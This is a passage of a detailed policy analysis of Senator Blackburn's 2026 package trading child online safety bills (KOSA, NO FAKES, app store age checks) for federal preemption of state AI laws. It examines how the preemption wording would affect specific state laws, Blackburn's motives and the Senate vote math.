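Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, said the plan would only prevent states from "legislating on the same subject matter addressed in the package", according to *White House's new push to block state AI laws*.

Under conflict preemption, the more common kind, federal law overrides a state law only if the two conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* gives two examples. A state law that prohibited gaming platforms from limiting any user's purchases would probably be overridden, because it would obstruct the federal rules. A state law that gave parents more control than the federal rules require might survive. Under subject-matter preemption, the parental control law could be overridden too, because Congress had already legislated on that subject.

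Which state laws are overridden depends a lot on how broadly Congress or a court defines the federal law's subject. Suppose Congress passes KOSA, and a state requires 15-year-olds to get a parent's permission before they open a social media account. KOSA has no such requirement. The state law stays in force if KOSA's subject is defined as the design of online services, but if it is defined as children's online safety, the state law is overridden and no federal rule on permission replaces it. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, passed a similar law in 2024 that requires social media companies to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent for minors.

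Congress has written clauses of this kind before, and small differences in wording have had large effects. Federal railroad law lets states regulate safety until there is a federal rule "covering the subject matter". In 1993 the Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly, in a case about a truck driver killed by a train at a Georgia crossing. Federal speed limits prevented his widow from arguing that the train was going too fast, but she could still argue that the crossing needed better warning devices. Federal airline law bars state rules "related to" prices, routes or services. The court read that phrase so broadly that states could not use their general consumer protection laws against misleading airfare advertisements.

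If the June package had used wording like the railroad law's, states would probably have lost only rules that closely matched the federal ones. With wording like the airline law's, they could have lost some of the consumer protection powers that Blackburn said they would keep.

### Three descriptions of the package

Cook's description is the narrowest because it ties preemption to the package's contents. She named KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification, so states would mainly have lost power over platforms' duties to minors, digital replicas and age checks. That looks limited compared with proposals to stop states from regulating the development of AI models, a contrast Biometric Update drew.

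Blackburn stated the same principle in her speech on 17 June, saying the preemption "only covers what is in the bill", according to MLex (2026). But she then said states could not legislate on children's online safety, creators' intellectual property, the protection of communities from high electricity rates and job loss, or censorship and bias in AI training. That list is much broader than the three bills. None of the bills Cook had named deals with electricity, jobs or AI training.

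If Blackburn meant her list literally, it would have stopped states from protecting households from the cost of supplying electricity to data centers. Most states regulate household electricity prices, and it is hard to believe that she wanted to prevent this. Her March draft also required reporting of jobs lost to AI. If the June package had contained only that requirement on jobs, states could have lost the power to legislate on AI layoffs and received a federal count of them in return.

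She also said the Federal Trade Commission would do much of the enforcement, while states, through their attorneys general, would keep their powers over consumer protection and other matters outside the four areas. These categories overlap, however. New Mexico used its consumer protection law to sue Meta over harm to children, a case Blackburn praised in the same speech. A similar lawsuit against a chatbot company would concern both consumer protection and children's online safety, and she did not explain whether a state could still bring it.

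The White House's description of the package covered the broadest range of state child safety laws. Mitchell, citing anonymous sources, reported that officials presented five points at the meeting with advocates on 8 June, two of them about preemption. Those two covered state laws that would be unenforceable anyway because they conflict with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act. They also covered all state social media protections, including age verification and parental consent, and "state GUARD Acts", presumably meaning state laws restricting minors' use of chatbots.

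The federal GUARD Act was not among the five points, and the advocates had to ask for it. The White House was therefore raising the possibility that states would lose their chatbot laws with no federal chatbot law to replace them. That is hard to reconcile with Cook's assurance that preemption would cover only what the package addressed.

The officials may have been describing an opening position, since Mitchell's sources said on 17 June that Blackburn's package would narrow the preemption. Politico had reported the week before that it was unresolved whether the administration wanted to block many state AI rules or only those on a few issues, such as checking the ages of social media users.

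### The state-law clauses in KOSA and the NO FAKES Act

Under section 301, the Senate version of KOSA would override a state law "only to the extent" that the two conflict, not merely because the state law covers the same subject. States could still pass laws that give minors greater protection.

Blackburn had kept that floor in her March draft. By June, she was promising both the text of KOSA and an end to state legislation on children's online safety. To deliver both, the negotiators would have had to rewrite section 301 or override it elsewhere in the package. People could therefore infer a lot about companies' obligations from the phrase "Senate version of KOSA," but very little about what states could do.

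Forty state attorneys general had urged the House to follow the Senate's version of KOSA, partly because they wanted states to keep the power to set stricter protections for minors, according to Mondaq's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*. They also wanted the duty of care. Blackburn's June package might have included that duty while removing the states' power to go further.

On this point, the House bill that Blackburn criticized as too weak may have left states more power. The Congressional Research Service found that the KIDS Act would preserve state laws that give minors greater protection, along with state contract, tort and product liability laws. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, told Axios that the clause was written so that states could pass stronger laws, "including those with a duty of care". A parent in a state with an active legislature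 might reasonably have preferred the weaker federal bill with that clause to a stronger one that barred states from legislating on the subject.

The NO FAKES Act comes much closer to setting a ceiling on state law. Its preemption clause, in the U.S. Senate text of 24 June, would override state legal claims over digital replicas in "an expressive work", presumably something like a song, film or video. A state law against using cloned voices in scam phone calls would probably be unaffected. Under the clause's two main exceptions, states could keep claims that existed on 2 January 2025 and continue to pass laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

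Senator Blackburn's office summarized this as preempting "future state laws". That is slightly misleading, because state laws passed after the January 2025 cutoff already exist but would not be protected as older laws. The blog Byte Back (2026) describes as uncertain the fate of a later New York law on "synthetic performers", computer-generated figures that seem human but do not resemble any identifiable performer. The law probably has a good chance of surviving, since the NO FAKES Act covers only replicas of identifiable people.

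### Five state laws

These five laws show how much the choice of description matters:

- Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses, has been in force since July 2024.
- Utah passed the first state law on age checks in app stores in March 2025. Texas passed a similar one, but a federal judge blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect.
- California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks.
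- California's SB 53, which took effect the same day, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state delayed the law, then cut it heavily in 2026.

No text of the package has been published, so every entry in this table is an inference. The entries assume that the package contained KOSA, the App Store Accountability Act, and the NO FAKES Act with its preemption clause unchanged.

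| State law | Cook's description | Blackburn's speech | White House points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Survives | Probably survives, but Tennessee may be unable to expand it | Not mentioned |
| Utah's app store law | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden at least where it conflicts with the federal act |
| California's SB 243 | Probably survives | Rules for minors overridden; other rules may survive | Rules for minors probably overridden |
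| California's SB 53 | Survives | Survives | Not mentioned |
| Colorado's AI law | Survives | Unclear | Not mentioned |

The ELVIS Act is the safest of the five because it predates the cutoff, but Tennessee might not be able to improve it. If the state created a new claim in 2027 against people who share AI-generated songs, a defendant could argue that federal law overrides the claim because it did not exist in January 2025.

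How broadly one defines the subject matters most for SB 243. KOSA mostly leaves out stand-alone chatbots, so under Cook's description California could argue that Congress had not addressed them. A company could reply that the package addressed children's online safety, and that a law about suicidal teenagers talking to chatbots falls within that subject. Blackburn's speech would support the company. The parts of SB 243 that protect adults would be easier to defend, but they are hard to separate from the parts that protect children, since the law's suicide prevention procedure covers users of any age.

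Whether the package would have overridden Colorado's law is unclear only because Blackburn included bias. When she talks about bias in AI, she usually means bias against conservatives, while Colorado was concerned with discrimination against job applicants, borrowers and others. She also referred to bias in training, and a rule on how an employer uses a hiring tool doesn't regulate training directly. A developer could argue that the only way to comply is to train the tool differently, but Colorado would probably win that argument unless Congress chose very broad wording.

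A package that followed Cook's description would have left both Colorado's law and SB 53 in force, even though Trump had singled out the Colorado law in the December executive order and the administration had asked Congress in March to stop states from regulating AI development. It would mainly have affected child safety laws, including many that Republican legislatures had passed. This probably helps to explain why some officials wanted to preempt more.

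### How the Obernolte–Trahan draft differed

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other House members from both parties released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would affect almost the opposite set of laws. For three years, it would preempt state laws on the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. States would also keep their general privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws, according to Lau and colleagues.

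California's SB 53 would be among the main laws affected. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" it, along with similar laws in New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The office also said the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

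In place of the state safety laws, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover risks from models a developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

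SB 243 and the ELVIS Act would probably survive the House draft, because they deal mainly with products and how people use them. Utah's app store law would too, since it doesn't regulate the development of AI models. In Colorado, rules for employers and lenders that use AI should survive, while any remaining duties on developers would be easier to challenge.

The House draft's three-year limit matters because, if the federal rules turned out to be weak, states would regain their powers around 2029 unless Congress acted again. Blackburn's office never mentioned a time limit, so states would presumably have lost their power over the package's subjects until Congress gave it back. Still, three years is a long time in AI, and the House draft would have blocked state laws on model development just as the models were becoming much more capable.

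Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the House draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". His group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Conservative child safety advocates applied nearly the same test as Steinhauser to Blackburn's package.

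### Objections from state legislators and advocates

Two state legislators heard Blackburn speak on 17 June and objected the same day. Melanie Sachs, a Maine state representative, had led a bill to pause data center construction in the state. The legislature passed it, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. Sachs told the conference that "there's no such thing as a light touch for preemption", MLex reported. She said people in Maine no longer assumed they could do nothing about AI and were now asking their local boards about data centers.

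Her objection is partly about who decides, so Blackburn could not fully answer it by writing a better federal rule. It is less certain that the package would have stopped a bill like hers. A pause on construction is a land use measure, whereas Blackburn had mentioned electricity rates and jobs. But Maine might justify a pause by pointing to electricity bills, and a developer could then argue that federal law barred states from legislating on that subject. A clause that broad would also be hard to reconcile with Trump's December order, which told officials not to propose preempting state laws on data center infrastructure.

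Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the New York Senate's technology committee, argued that existing law was clearly not enough, citing chatbots that had helped young people harm themselves and lawsuits over bias in hiring software. She said states had to remain "idea beds for a good national standard". Her hiring example may not count against Blackburn, since the package as Cook described it would have left laws against such bias in place. The chatbot example is stronger because California had a companion chatbot law in force by January 2026, while Congress was still debating its own.

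Blackburn took no questions after the speech, so she did not reply to either of them directly. She argued that the preemption was limited and that regulation must not let China win the race to develop AI. She also warned against writing laws for a particular technology, because a new generation of it would arrive "before the ink is dry on the bill".

This last argument supports flexible standards such as KOSA's duty of care, which doesn't depend on any particular app or feature, but it is a weak argument for preemption. If the technology changes that quickly, lawmakers have to be able to respond, and Congress may be too slow. Blackburn had been trying to get KOSA through Congress since 2022. Preemption could also block laws that states haven't passed yet, which a list of the laws overridden on the first day would leave out. One conservative child safety advocate told Politico that the worry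 was a deal that would "block some future action that we need on the state level".

Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, who did not oppose all preemption, told Mitchell that Congress had to match it to the federal protections in the same bill. He said his organization would fight any version that would "preempt far more than what you protect". Blackburn publicly accepted the same principle when she said that the package limited preemption to matters related to its child safety bills. They might still have disagreed about a law like Tennessee's on parental consent, which concerns the same subject as KOSA but provides a protection that KOSA does not. Some advocates were waiting to read the preemption clause before endorsing the package, which seems sensible given how much the three descriptions differed.

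Blackburn could have answered most of the objections about children by leaving section 301 of KOSA unchanged. States would have kept their stricter laws, and the attorneys general and Cochrane would have had much less to object to. But the White House, after spending a year trying to get control over state AI laws, would have gained little beyond the digital replica clause and possibly a national rule for app stores.

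## Why did Blackburn lead the talks?

Blackburn probably led the talks because she badly wanted the bills in the package, and because the White House needed the support of someone who had helped defeat preemption a year earlier. Her campaign for governor of Tennessee helps explain why she tied the effort so closely to Trump and why she was in a hurry. Neither she nor the White House publicly explained how she came to lead, so much of what reporters, commentators and rivals wrote about her motives is inference.

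### The bills she had worked on for years

Blackburn was working on the main bills in the package long before anyone offered to trade them for preemption. She introduced KOSA in February 2022. The first draft of the NO FAKES Act followed on 12 October 2023. Her Senate office's announcement, *Blackburn, Coons, Tillis, Klobuchar Announce Draft Of Bill* (2023), quoted the argument that songwriters and actors "deserve the right to own their name, image, and likeness". Both dates are well before her campaign for governor began in August 2025.

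Axios reported in July 2025 that her main motives for killing the moratorium were her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long fight for child safety laws. It gave no source for that judgment, but her conduct fits it. She said at the time that failure on KOSA was "not an option", and over the following year she kept rejecting the House version, which would have been much easier to pass. The dates and the refusals are better evidence of her motives than the statements, because any senator's office will say that the senator acts from conviction.

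Conviction doesn't fully explain the trade, though. Blumenthal had worked on KOSA for just as long and refused to link it with preemption. Blackburn was willing to limit stricter state child safety laws, and her office did not list the GUARD Act in the package. Someone who cared only about child safety would be unlikely to make those concessions unless she thought the bills could not pass any other way. Blackburn had some reason to think so, because the main obstacle to KOSA was the House, where Republican leaders were more likely to listen to the White House than to additional Senate cosponsors.

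### Why the White House needed her

Reporters had seen Blackburn's support as important since March, when Kim and O'Brien wrote that AI legislation could rely heavily on Republicans like her. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* made the same point in June. The best evidence that the White House wanted her is the account, summarized by PYMNTS, of March discussions about using the NO FAKES Act to win her over. That account does not come from her office.

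Blackburn's own vote was only one of the 60 the package needed, and her reputation probably mattered more. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project said officials understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption", according to *White House's new push to block state AI laws*. His group wanted strong child safety bills, so he had an interest in describing them as necessary for a deal, but the need for 60 Senate votes supports his claim. Mitchell reported, citing unnamed sources, that child safety groups "largely trust" Blackburn to produce a package that protects children. Some of those sources may have been Blackburn's allies, and some advocates still wanted to read the text first.

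Republicans also had to consider the midterm elections. A conservative leader with doubts about preemption told Mitchell that this was the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of the "populist AI revolt". The leader feared that Democrats would otherwise campaign as the "pro-family" party. A poll that Schweppe's organization commissioned found 83% support for age verification in app stores. The poll may overstate support because an advocacy group commissioned it, but few politicians would want to oppose even a much smaller majority. Blackburn could present a deal as a victory over technology companies, which would have been harder for David Sacks, who had spent the previous year arguing against regulation.

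The White House did not openly support Blackburn in June, though one might expect it to have done so if it needed her this much. It could also have written the text itself and then asked for her vote. The claim that she was leading the talks came from her own office. Lori Trahan spoke of Blackburn "being charged with putting it together", which suggests that somebody gave her the job, but Trahan had a competing bill and was describing what she had heard.

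### Did Trump ask her to do it?

Blackburn said more than once that Trump had asked her to write her AI bill. In April she told Mitchell that she had spoken "directly with the president" while preparing it and had worked with a coalition that included people in the White House. This fits the reports in The Washington Times and MLex that she worked with Sacks.

These accounts mostly seem to come from Blackburn. She had a reason to give them, because Republican colleagues would find it harder to ignore a senator carrying out the president's wishes. But inventing such a request would have been risky, because Trump or his aides could have denied it, and there is no sign that they did. She also had access to him. Duball described a reported White House meeting on 20 July between Trump and Republican senators, including Blackburn and Cruz, about the package. But even if Trump encouraged her to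 draft a bill, nobody has reported that he chose her to lead the June talks.

Nathan Leamer jokingly called Blackburn's bill the "name, image, and likeness" version of the White House framework, meaning that she had used Trump's name for a bill that did not contain his policy. The phrase usually refers to a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, which the NO FAKES Act would protect. Mitchell reported Blackburn's claim about the president's request as her answer to Leamer.

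Although Leamer wanted lighter rules than Blackburn did, he was partly right. Her draft shared the four Cs with Trump's December order but conflicted with the White House framework on several important issues. Her answer doesn't settle the matter, because Trump could have asked for a bill and then disliked her draft.

Blackburn had also been putting herself forward. Axios described the March draft as her case for leading the Senate's work on Trump's AI agenda. When the White House published its own framework two days later, she called it a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the "important discussion", almost as if it were joining her effort. In an opinion column, *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan inferred that she had released the bill to "stake claim to the MAGA approach on AI governance". The column did not cite anyone close to her, but the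 bill's name, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, strongly supports that inference. By June she had spent six months trying to become the senator the White House would negotiate with, so it may not have needed to appoint her.

### The primary against John Rose

Blackburn entered the governor's race on 6 August 2025, five weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium. Term limits prevented Governor Bill Lee from running again. Her main opponent in the Republican primary was John Rose, a US representative who also backed Trump, according to the Associated Press's *Sen. Marsha Blackburn jumps into race for Tennessee governor* (2025). State representative Monty Fritts also ran.

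Zweifel-Keegan suggested that a legislative victory and Trump's endorsement would both help Blackburn at home. Trump had come close to endorsing her at a rally in January 2026, when he called her "an incredible person" and said he had "begged" her not to leave the Senate. She posted a clip online, thanked him and promised, "I will NEVER let you down!" Rose's spokesperson replied that Trump had praised Rose too, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Trump* (2026).

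On a flight to Memphis in the spring, Trump told members of Congress from Tennessee that he would not endorse Blackburn because Rose had been loyal to him. Two people who were there confirmed the conversation to the Nashville Banner (*Trump says he won't endorse in Tennessee's governor's race*). One thought he meant to stay out of the primary altogether, but added that he "has been known to change his mind". A witness guessed that Trump held it against Blackburn that she had voted to certify the 2020 election. Rose had voted against certification. In mid-June Trump was still refusing to choose between them.

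The possibility of an endorsement gave Blackburn a reason to please the president while she was negotiating with his staff, but there are no reports that she sought it through the talks or that he offered it in return. She also led Rose by dozens of points in the polls that spring, so an endorsement would have been welcome but hardly essential.

The race was closer than that. Blackburn won the primary on 6 August 2026 with 43.8% of the vote, against 32.7% for Rose and 23.4% for Fritts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sen. Marsha Blackburn wins GOP nomination for Tennessee governor*. Rose had put $13 million of his own money into the campaign, more than the $10.8 million Blackburn raised in total. Both opponents argued that she was not close enough to Trump, according to CBS News's *Sen. Marsha Blackburn wins Republican primary for Tennessee governor*. Months of public work on a bill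 bearing Trump's name would have helped her answer that criticism.

Trump endorsed Blackburn the next day, when she was already the nominee in a heavily Republican state. Stephenson (2026) reported in *After Ogles' primary defeat, Trump flips endorsement to Hatcher* that he had backed a candidate in all nine of Tennessee's congressional primaries, so he was evidently willing to take sides in the state but had chosen not to in this race. His endorsement is therefore poor evidence that her work on AI had earned her anything.

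Her advertising shows that she thought voters would like the child safety part of that work. Three days before the primary, Marsha Blackburn's campaign announced a commercial that combined Trump's praise with the line that she "took on Big Tech to protect our kids online" (*Marsha Blackburn Releases Latest TV Ad in Race for Tennessee Governor*, 2026). It did not mention AI or limits on state laws. She could have made the same boast without offering the White House anything, and the trade might have been awkward for her. If it had passed and she had won, she would have governed a state with less power to regulate AI than it had under Lee, who had asked Congress a year earlier to leave that power alone.

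The campaign explains her closeness to Trump better than it explains her choice of bills. The month she entered the race, she introduced a bipartisan bill to protect artists from unauthorized AI training, according to TIME (2025). She put a similar rule in her March draft despite the administration's position, which suggests that pleasing the president was not her only aim.

### Her last year in the Senate

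Blackburn said in January that 2026 would be the year "that we get this across the finish line". The Washington Times pointed out that it might also be her last year in Congress. If she became governor, she would leave the Senate in January 2027, around the time every unfinished bill in that Congress expired. KOSA might pass later, but she would not be there to vote for it or defend the duty of care.

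Axios wrote on 24 June that Blackburn was unlikely to give up on the deal, "especially as she looks to cement her legacy in the Senate". This was the reporter's interpretation, and the article quoted nobody to support it. She did face a deadline, but only if she won the election and left the Senate. If she had lost, she could have returned to a Senate term that runs until 2031, as Zweifel-Keegan noted. But she had a large lead in the polls, which gave her good reason to plan on leaving.

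The approaching deadline could help explain why she was willing to make a trade that Blumenthal refused, since she, unlike him, probably could not hope for better terms from the next Congress. But she had already made a short-lived deal with Cruz in June 2025, before she announced her campaign, although people in Tennessee had long expected her to run. Her likely departure seems to have made a bargain more urgent without being the reason she was open to one.

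### Why Cruz did not lead

Ted Cruz's position and record made him the more obvious person to lead the talks. He chaired the Commerce Committee, supported preemption, and had worked on child safety himself. He had led the effort to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing sexually explicit images of people without their consent. His Kids Off Social Media Act had cleared the committee with support from both parties, and he had introduced a chatbot bill with one other Republican and two Democrats.

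The White House already had Cruz's support for preemption. It needed people who had opposed the moratorium, and they had little reason to trust Cruz, who had written it. His committee also had authority over only part of the package, while Blackburn sat on both committees involved. These are reasonable guesses about why the White House dealt with her, but no official has confirmed them.

Cruz also seems to have had little to do with her plan at first. In January he told The Washington Times that he had not seen it. Her office sent him the draft before releasing it in March, Axios reported, but it was unclear what he thought of it after their fight over the moratorium. That summer he told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which was based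 on Politico's reporting. Raw Story presents this as part of a long feud. Cruz may well have resented what happened in 2025, but many people without a grudge also doubted that the package could get 60 votes.

On 21 July Cruz said that if Blackburn introduced the bill with narrow preemption, he intended to bring it up in committee and "would expect to support it". NAMIC (2026), a trade association for insurers, called this a pivot from his earlier position. Cruz could let Blackburn negotiate and take the blame if the talks failed, because KOSA would normally still have to go through the committee he chaired.

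## What leverage did each side hold?

Blackburn could make preemption acceptable to some of the people who had fought it in 2025. The White House could offer her help in the House of Representatives, where KOSA had stalled. Neither controlled the Democratic votes the package needed in the Senate. Blackburn acted with more urgency, but the White House probably needed the deal more, because it had no other realistic way to get a law limiting state AI rules.

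### Counting to 60

Republicans won a 53-47 Senate majority in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Hold an Early Edge to Keep Senate Majority in 2026* (2025). Even if all 53 Republicans backed the package, it needed seven votes from the Democratic side to end a filibuster, plus one more for each Republican who voted no or was absent.

| Republicans lost | Who they might be | Democratic votes needed |
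|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 7 |
| 4 | Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins, who opposed the 2025 moratorium | 11 |
| 5 | The same four and Blackburn | 12 |
| 11 | Every Republican who had not sponsored KOSA | 18 |

The rows are only illustrations. Hawley might have supported a package that included his GUARD Act, and some Republicans who disliked KOSA might have accepted it to get preemption. But a few defections would have pushed the target well above seven.

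Without preemption, KOSA had more than enough sponsors to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. Legisletter's *S. 1748*, a bill-tracking page, counts 75 cosponsors: 41 Republicans, 33 Democrats and one independent. Blackburn brings the total to 76, which is 16 more than needed. Adding preemption of state AI laws could attract at most the 11 Republicans who had not signed, and it risked losing the 34 sponsors from the Democratic side. The trade therefore probably made KOSA harder to pass in the Senate, and it made sense for Blackburn only if the White House could get the bill through the House.

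The list of sponsors on BillTrack50 also shows that the parts of the package fitted together awkwardly. It does not include Mike Lee, who sponsored the App Store Accountability Act. Lee had voted against KOSA in 2024, so he would have had to accept a bill he had opposed in order to pass his own. Ted Cruz is not on the list either, although he had promised to get KOSA through the Senate.

### What Blackburn could deliver

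If Blackburn had withheld her vote, the White House would have needed eight Democrats instead of seven. Her public opposition would have hurt the White House much more. A Democrat thinking of accepting preemption in exchange for KOSA could hardly have defended that trade if KOSA's Republican author called it a bad one, and Republicans who disliked preemption would have had an ally with a record of winning.

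Blackburn's support had value because many child safety advocates trusted her and she had defended state laws when that meant opposing the chair of the Commerce Committee. Some skeptics of preemption would at least read a clause that she described as narrow.

Blackburn also had an alternative to a deal, since the NO FAKES Act cleared the Judiciary Committee in June without any agreement on state AI laws. Cruz had made his promise on KOSA at a rally of bereaved parents on 12 May, almost four weeks before the talks became public. SAVE's *Senate Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz Promises to Pass the Kids Online* (2026) described his appearance there as a surprise. Breaking a promise made in front of those parents would have embarrassed him, which gave Blackburn some protection against delay.

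But she chaired only a subcommittee and could not schedule a vote in either full committee. She had no control over the House and expected to leave the Senate in January. Because she had walked away from a deal in 2025, she could credibly threaten to walk away from another, but anyone negotiating with her had to wonder whether she would keep her side of it. Soon after the 2025 vote, people close to the negotiations in both parties were frustrated with how it had gone, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

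### What the White House could deliver

Trump's endorsement gave him more leverage than his signature, especially in the House. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if everyone votes, and KOSA had 76 sponsors. But few Republicans would want to override a president of their own party, and many would want to know his position before voting at all.

Trump could also add new conditions to a deal. According to Lau and colleagues, he said in June that he would sign legislation on foreign surveillance powers only if Congress attached a voter ID bill, which most observers thought could not pass the Senate. The powers had lapsed on 12 June after Congress repeatedly failed to agree on an extension. Blackburn could not assume that Trump would ask for nothing more once she had an agreement with his staff.

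The administration could also weaken state laws without Congress, as it did in Blackburn's home state of Tennessee. Ken Yager, a Republican state senator, had proposed safety and transparency rules for AI companies. At a hearing on 7 April, he told colleagues that a phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of the bill "at the suggestion of the White House", Axios reported. The bill originally resembled the transparency laws in California and New York, but Yager said the amended version covered "only chatbots". A Nebraska bill shrank in much the same way, and the White House sent Utah officials a letter opposing a Republican bill there.

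Some of Axios' sources described the White House's involvement in state AI bills as pressure, while a source familiar with the matter said the bills had come up in broader conversations about the president's priorities. Either way, the White House got narrower bills without delivering the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in return. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) had already found that Republican legislators in several states were holding back for fear of angering the White House.

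This method works best on politicians who need Trump's goodwill. It was unlikely to persuade Democratic lawmakers in California or New York, whose laws on powerful models the administration disliked most. Even in Tennessee, the bill kept its rules for chatbots. The December executive order was supposed to reach the other states, but by June it had produced no known lawsuit against any of them. A future president could also withdraw the order. Only Congress could give AI companies a limit on state laws that would outlast the administration.

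### A divided White House

Congress had already rejected preemption of state AI laws in the budget bill and left it out of the defense bill. Axios reported that the officials trying again in June still disagreed about how many of those laws a deal should override.

Internal divisions can help negotiators, who can say their colleagues won't accept another concession, but only if someone can eventually approve a deal. Michael Kratsios and the other officials who met advocates on 8 June presented five points but said the White House had no position on them. Blackburn could have given up part of KOSA for a narrow preemption clause and then found that another office wanted a broader one.

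The division among officials also hurt the White House with outside advocates. Those willing to accept a limited clause had to consider whether officials would try to widen it before the final vote. Some advocates wanted to see the text before endorsing anything, and the officials' arguments prolonged their wait.

### Cruz and the House leaders

Cruz probably could not have defeated KOSA in a Commerce Committee vote, since Legisletter counts 19 of the committee's 28 members as cosponsors. But he could decide when the committee would vote and what else would be in the bill. He was also preparing his own package, so he could hold up Blackburn's version and offer his instead. He would still have needed support from the same Democrats, though, and he would not have had Blackburn's record of opposing the moratorium to reassure them.

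House leaders were harder for her to deal with. Guthrie wanted AI preemption, so the White House could hope to interest him in the trade. But he already had his own version of KOSA and didn't need Blackburn to pass it through the House. Mitchell reported in April that some House members considered the duty of care an infringement of free speech. Blackburn told Mitchell that "now the court has spoken", referring to that spring's verdicts against social media companies. The verdicts supported her claim that product design can harm children, but they did not settle whether a federal duty of care would be constitutional.

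The House agreement of 22 June gave Blackburn another reason to doubt the White House's influence. It left out the App Store Accountability Act, one of the two bills that officials had described two weeks earlier as the core of their plan. *Statement* (2026), from ACT, a trade association for app developers, praised House negotiators for their "abandonment" of the bill and urged the Senate to do the same. The House committee had approved a version separately in March, so the bill could still have received a vote. The White House may never have asked House leaders to include it in the agreement, but if it did, they refused.

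If the Senate had passed Blackburn's whole package and the House had then removed the duty of care but kept the limits on states, the bill would have returned to the Senate, where opponents could have filibustered it again. Blackburn could have denounced the change, but she would have needed Democrats to help her block it. Their votes would have protected her from a bad deal, though they also made any deal hard to reach.

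### Why Democrats could wait

Schumer told Punchbowl News in an interview released on 13 June that Democrats were "poised to take back the Senate", according to Washington Examiner's *Schumer says Democrats are 'poised to take the Senate'* (2026). They needed a net gain of four seats to reach 51. Party leaders usually sound confident before elections, so his prediction is weak evidence about the result, but it shows why he might not have wanted to give up much in June. With a majority, Democrats would choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reached the floor.

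Democrats could get better terms by waiting, but they would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, as well as Trump's signature. Schumer also did not object to all preemption. Zweifel-Keegan described both Senate leaders as "bullish" about passing an AI bill that would override some state laws.

Republicans hoped public opinion would make it politically harmful for Democrats to wait. An American Principles Project poll found 81% support for age checks on pornography websites, a measure that child safety groups wanted to add to the package. But Democrats could answer that they supported KOSA and objected only to the limits on states. Thirty-four members of their caucus had sponsored the bill, so voters had some reason to believe them. A bereaved mother told Mitchell that whichever party passed a strong bill without restricting the states would have "a winning issue".

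The package also offered Democrats little that was new. Many already supported KOSA, and the Judiciary Committee's Democrats had just voted for the NO FAKES Act. Lori Trahan wanted federal standards for the most powerful AI models, but nothing in the accounts of Blackburn's package addressed that. In June the administration temporarily imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. Lau and colleagues quoted Trahan's complaint that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use new models, with no law or oversight.

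Blackburn's plan to rely on the FTC for enforcement became harder to sell to Democrats in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from being fired at will. By accepting the deal, Democrats would have taken powers away from states, many with Democratic attorneys general, and left much of the enforcement to an agency under Trump's control. Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026) warned that the FTC would use KOSA to control what people see online. For the White House, the ruling made a duty of care less risky in the short run because the president's own appointees would choose which companies to sue, though a future Democratic president would have the same power.

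Jon Schweppe thought the White House's involvement had greatly improved the odds, but he did not know whether Democrats would vote for any package with preemption. If they would not, he also did not know whether Republicans would support child safety bills without it, according to *White House's new push to block state AI laws*.

### Advocates and Mike Davis

Child safety groups had no vote, but they had brought down the 2025 compromise within a day. They could be patient in June because, if the talks failed, state laws would stay in force, lawsuits would continue, and KOSA would still have its sponsors. Some groups would support a deal only if it included the GUARD Act, which was not in the White House's outline.

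Leaving out bereaved parents may have simplified the talks, but it also opened the negotiators to criticism. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, cited the parents' absence in its late June newsletter, *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court*, in asking whether core parts of KOSA were at risk. These parents were the bill's most persuasive supporters, and if they had opposed the final text, Blackburn would have struggled to present it as a victory for families.

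Mike Davis could criticize a final bill from the right. He had praised Blackburn's December plan for covering all four Cs, including conservatives. Her spokesperson's description on 8 June left conservatives out, and if the final bill did too, he would have an obvious reason to object.

Blackburn's mention of conservatives in her 17 June speech may have helped her with conservatives like Davis, but a provision about censorship of conservatives would probably have lost her Democratic votes. She could not easily satisfy both groups, and the Democrats had more leverage because of the vote count.

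### How the verdicts changed the bargaining

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta after finding its platforms harmful to children's mental health. The penalty equals about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion (Fortune, 2026).
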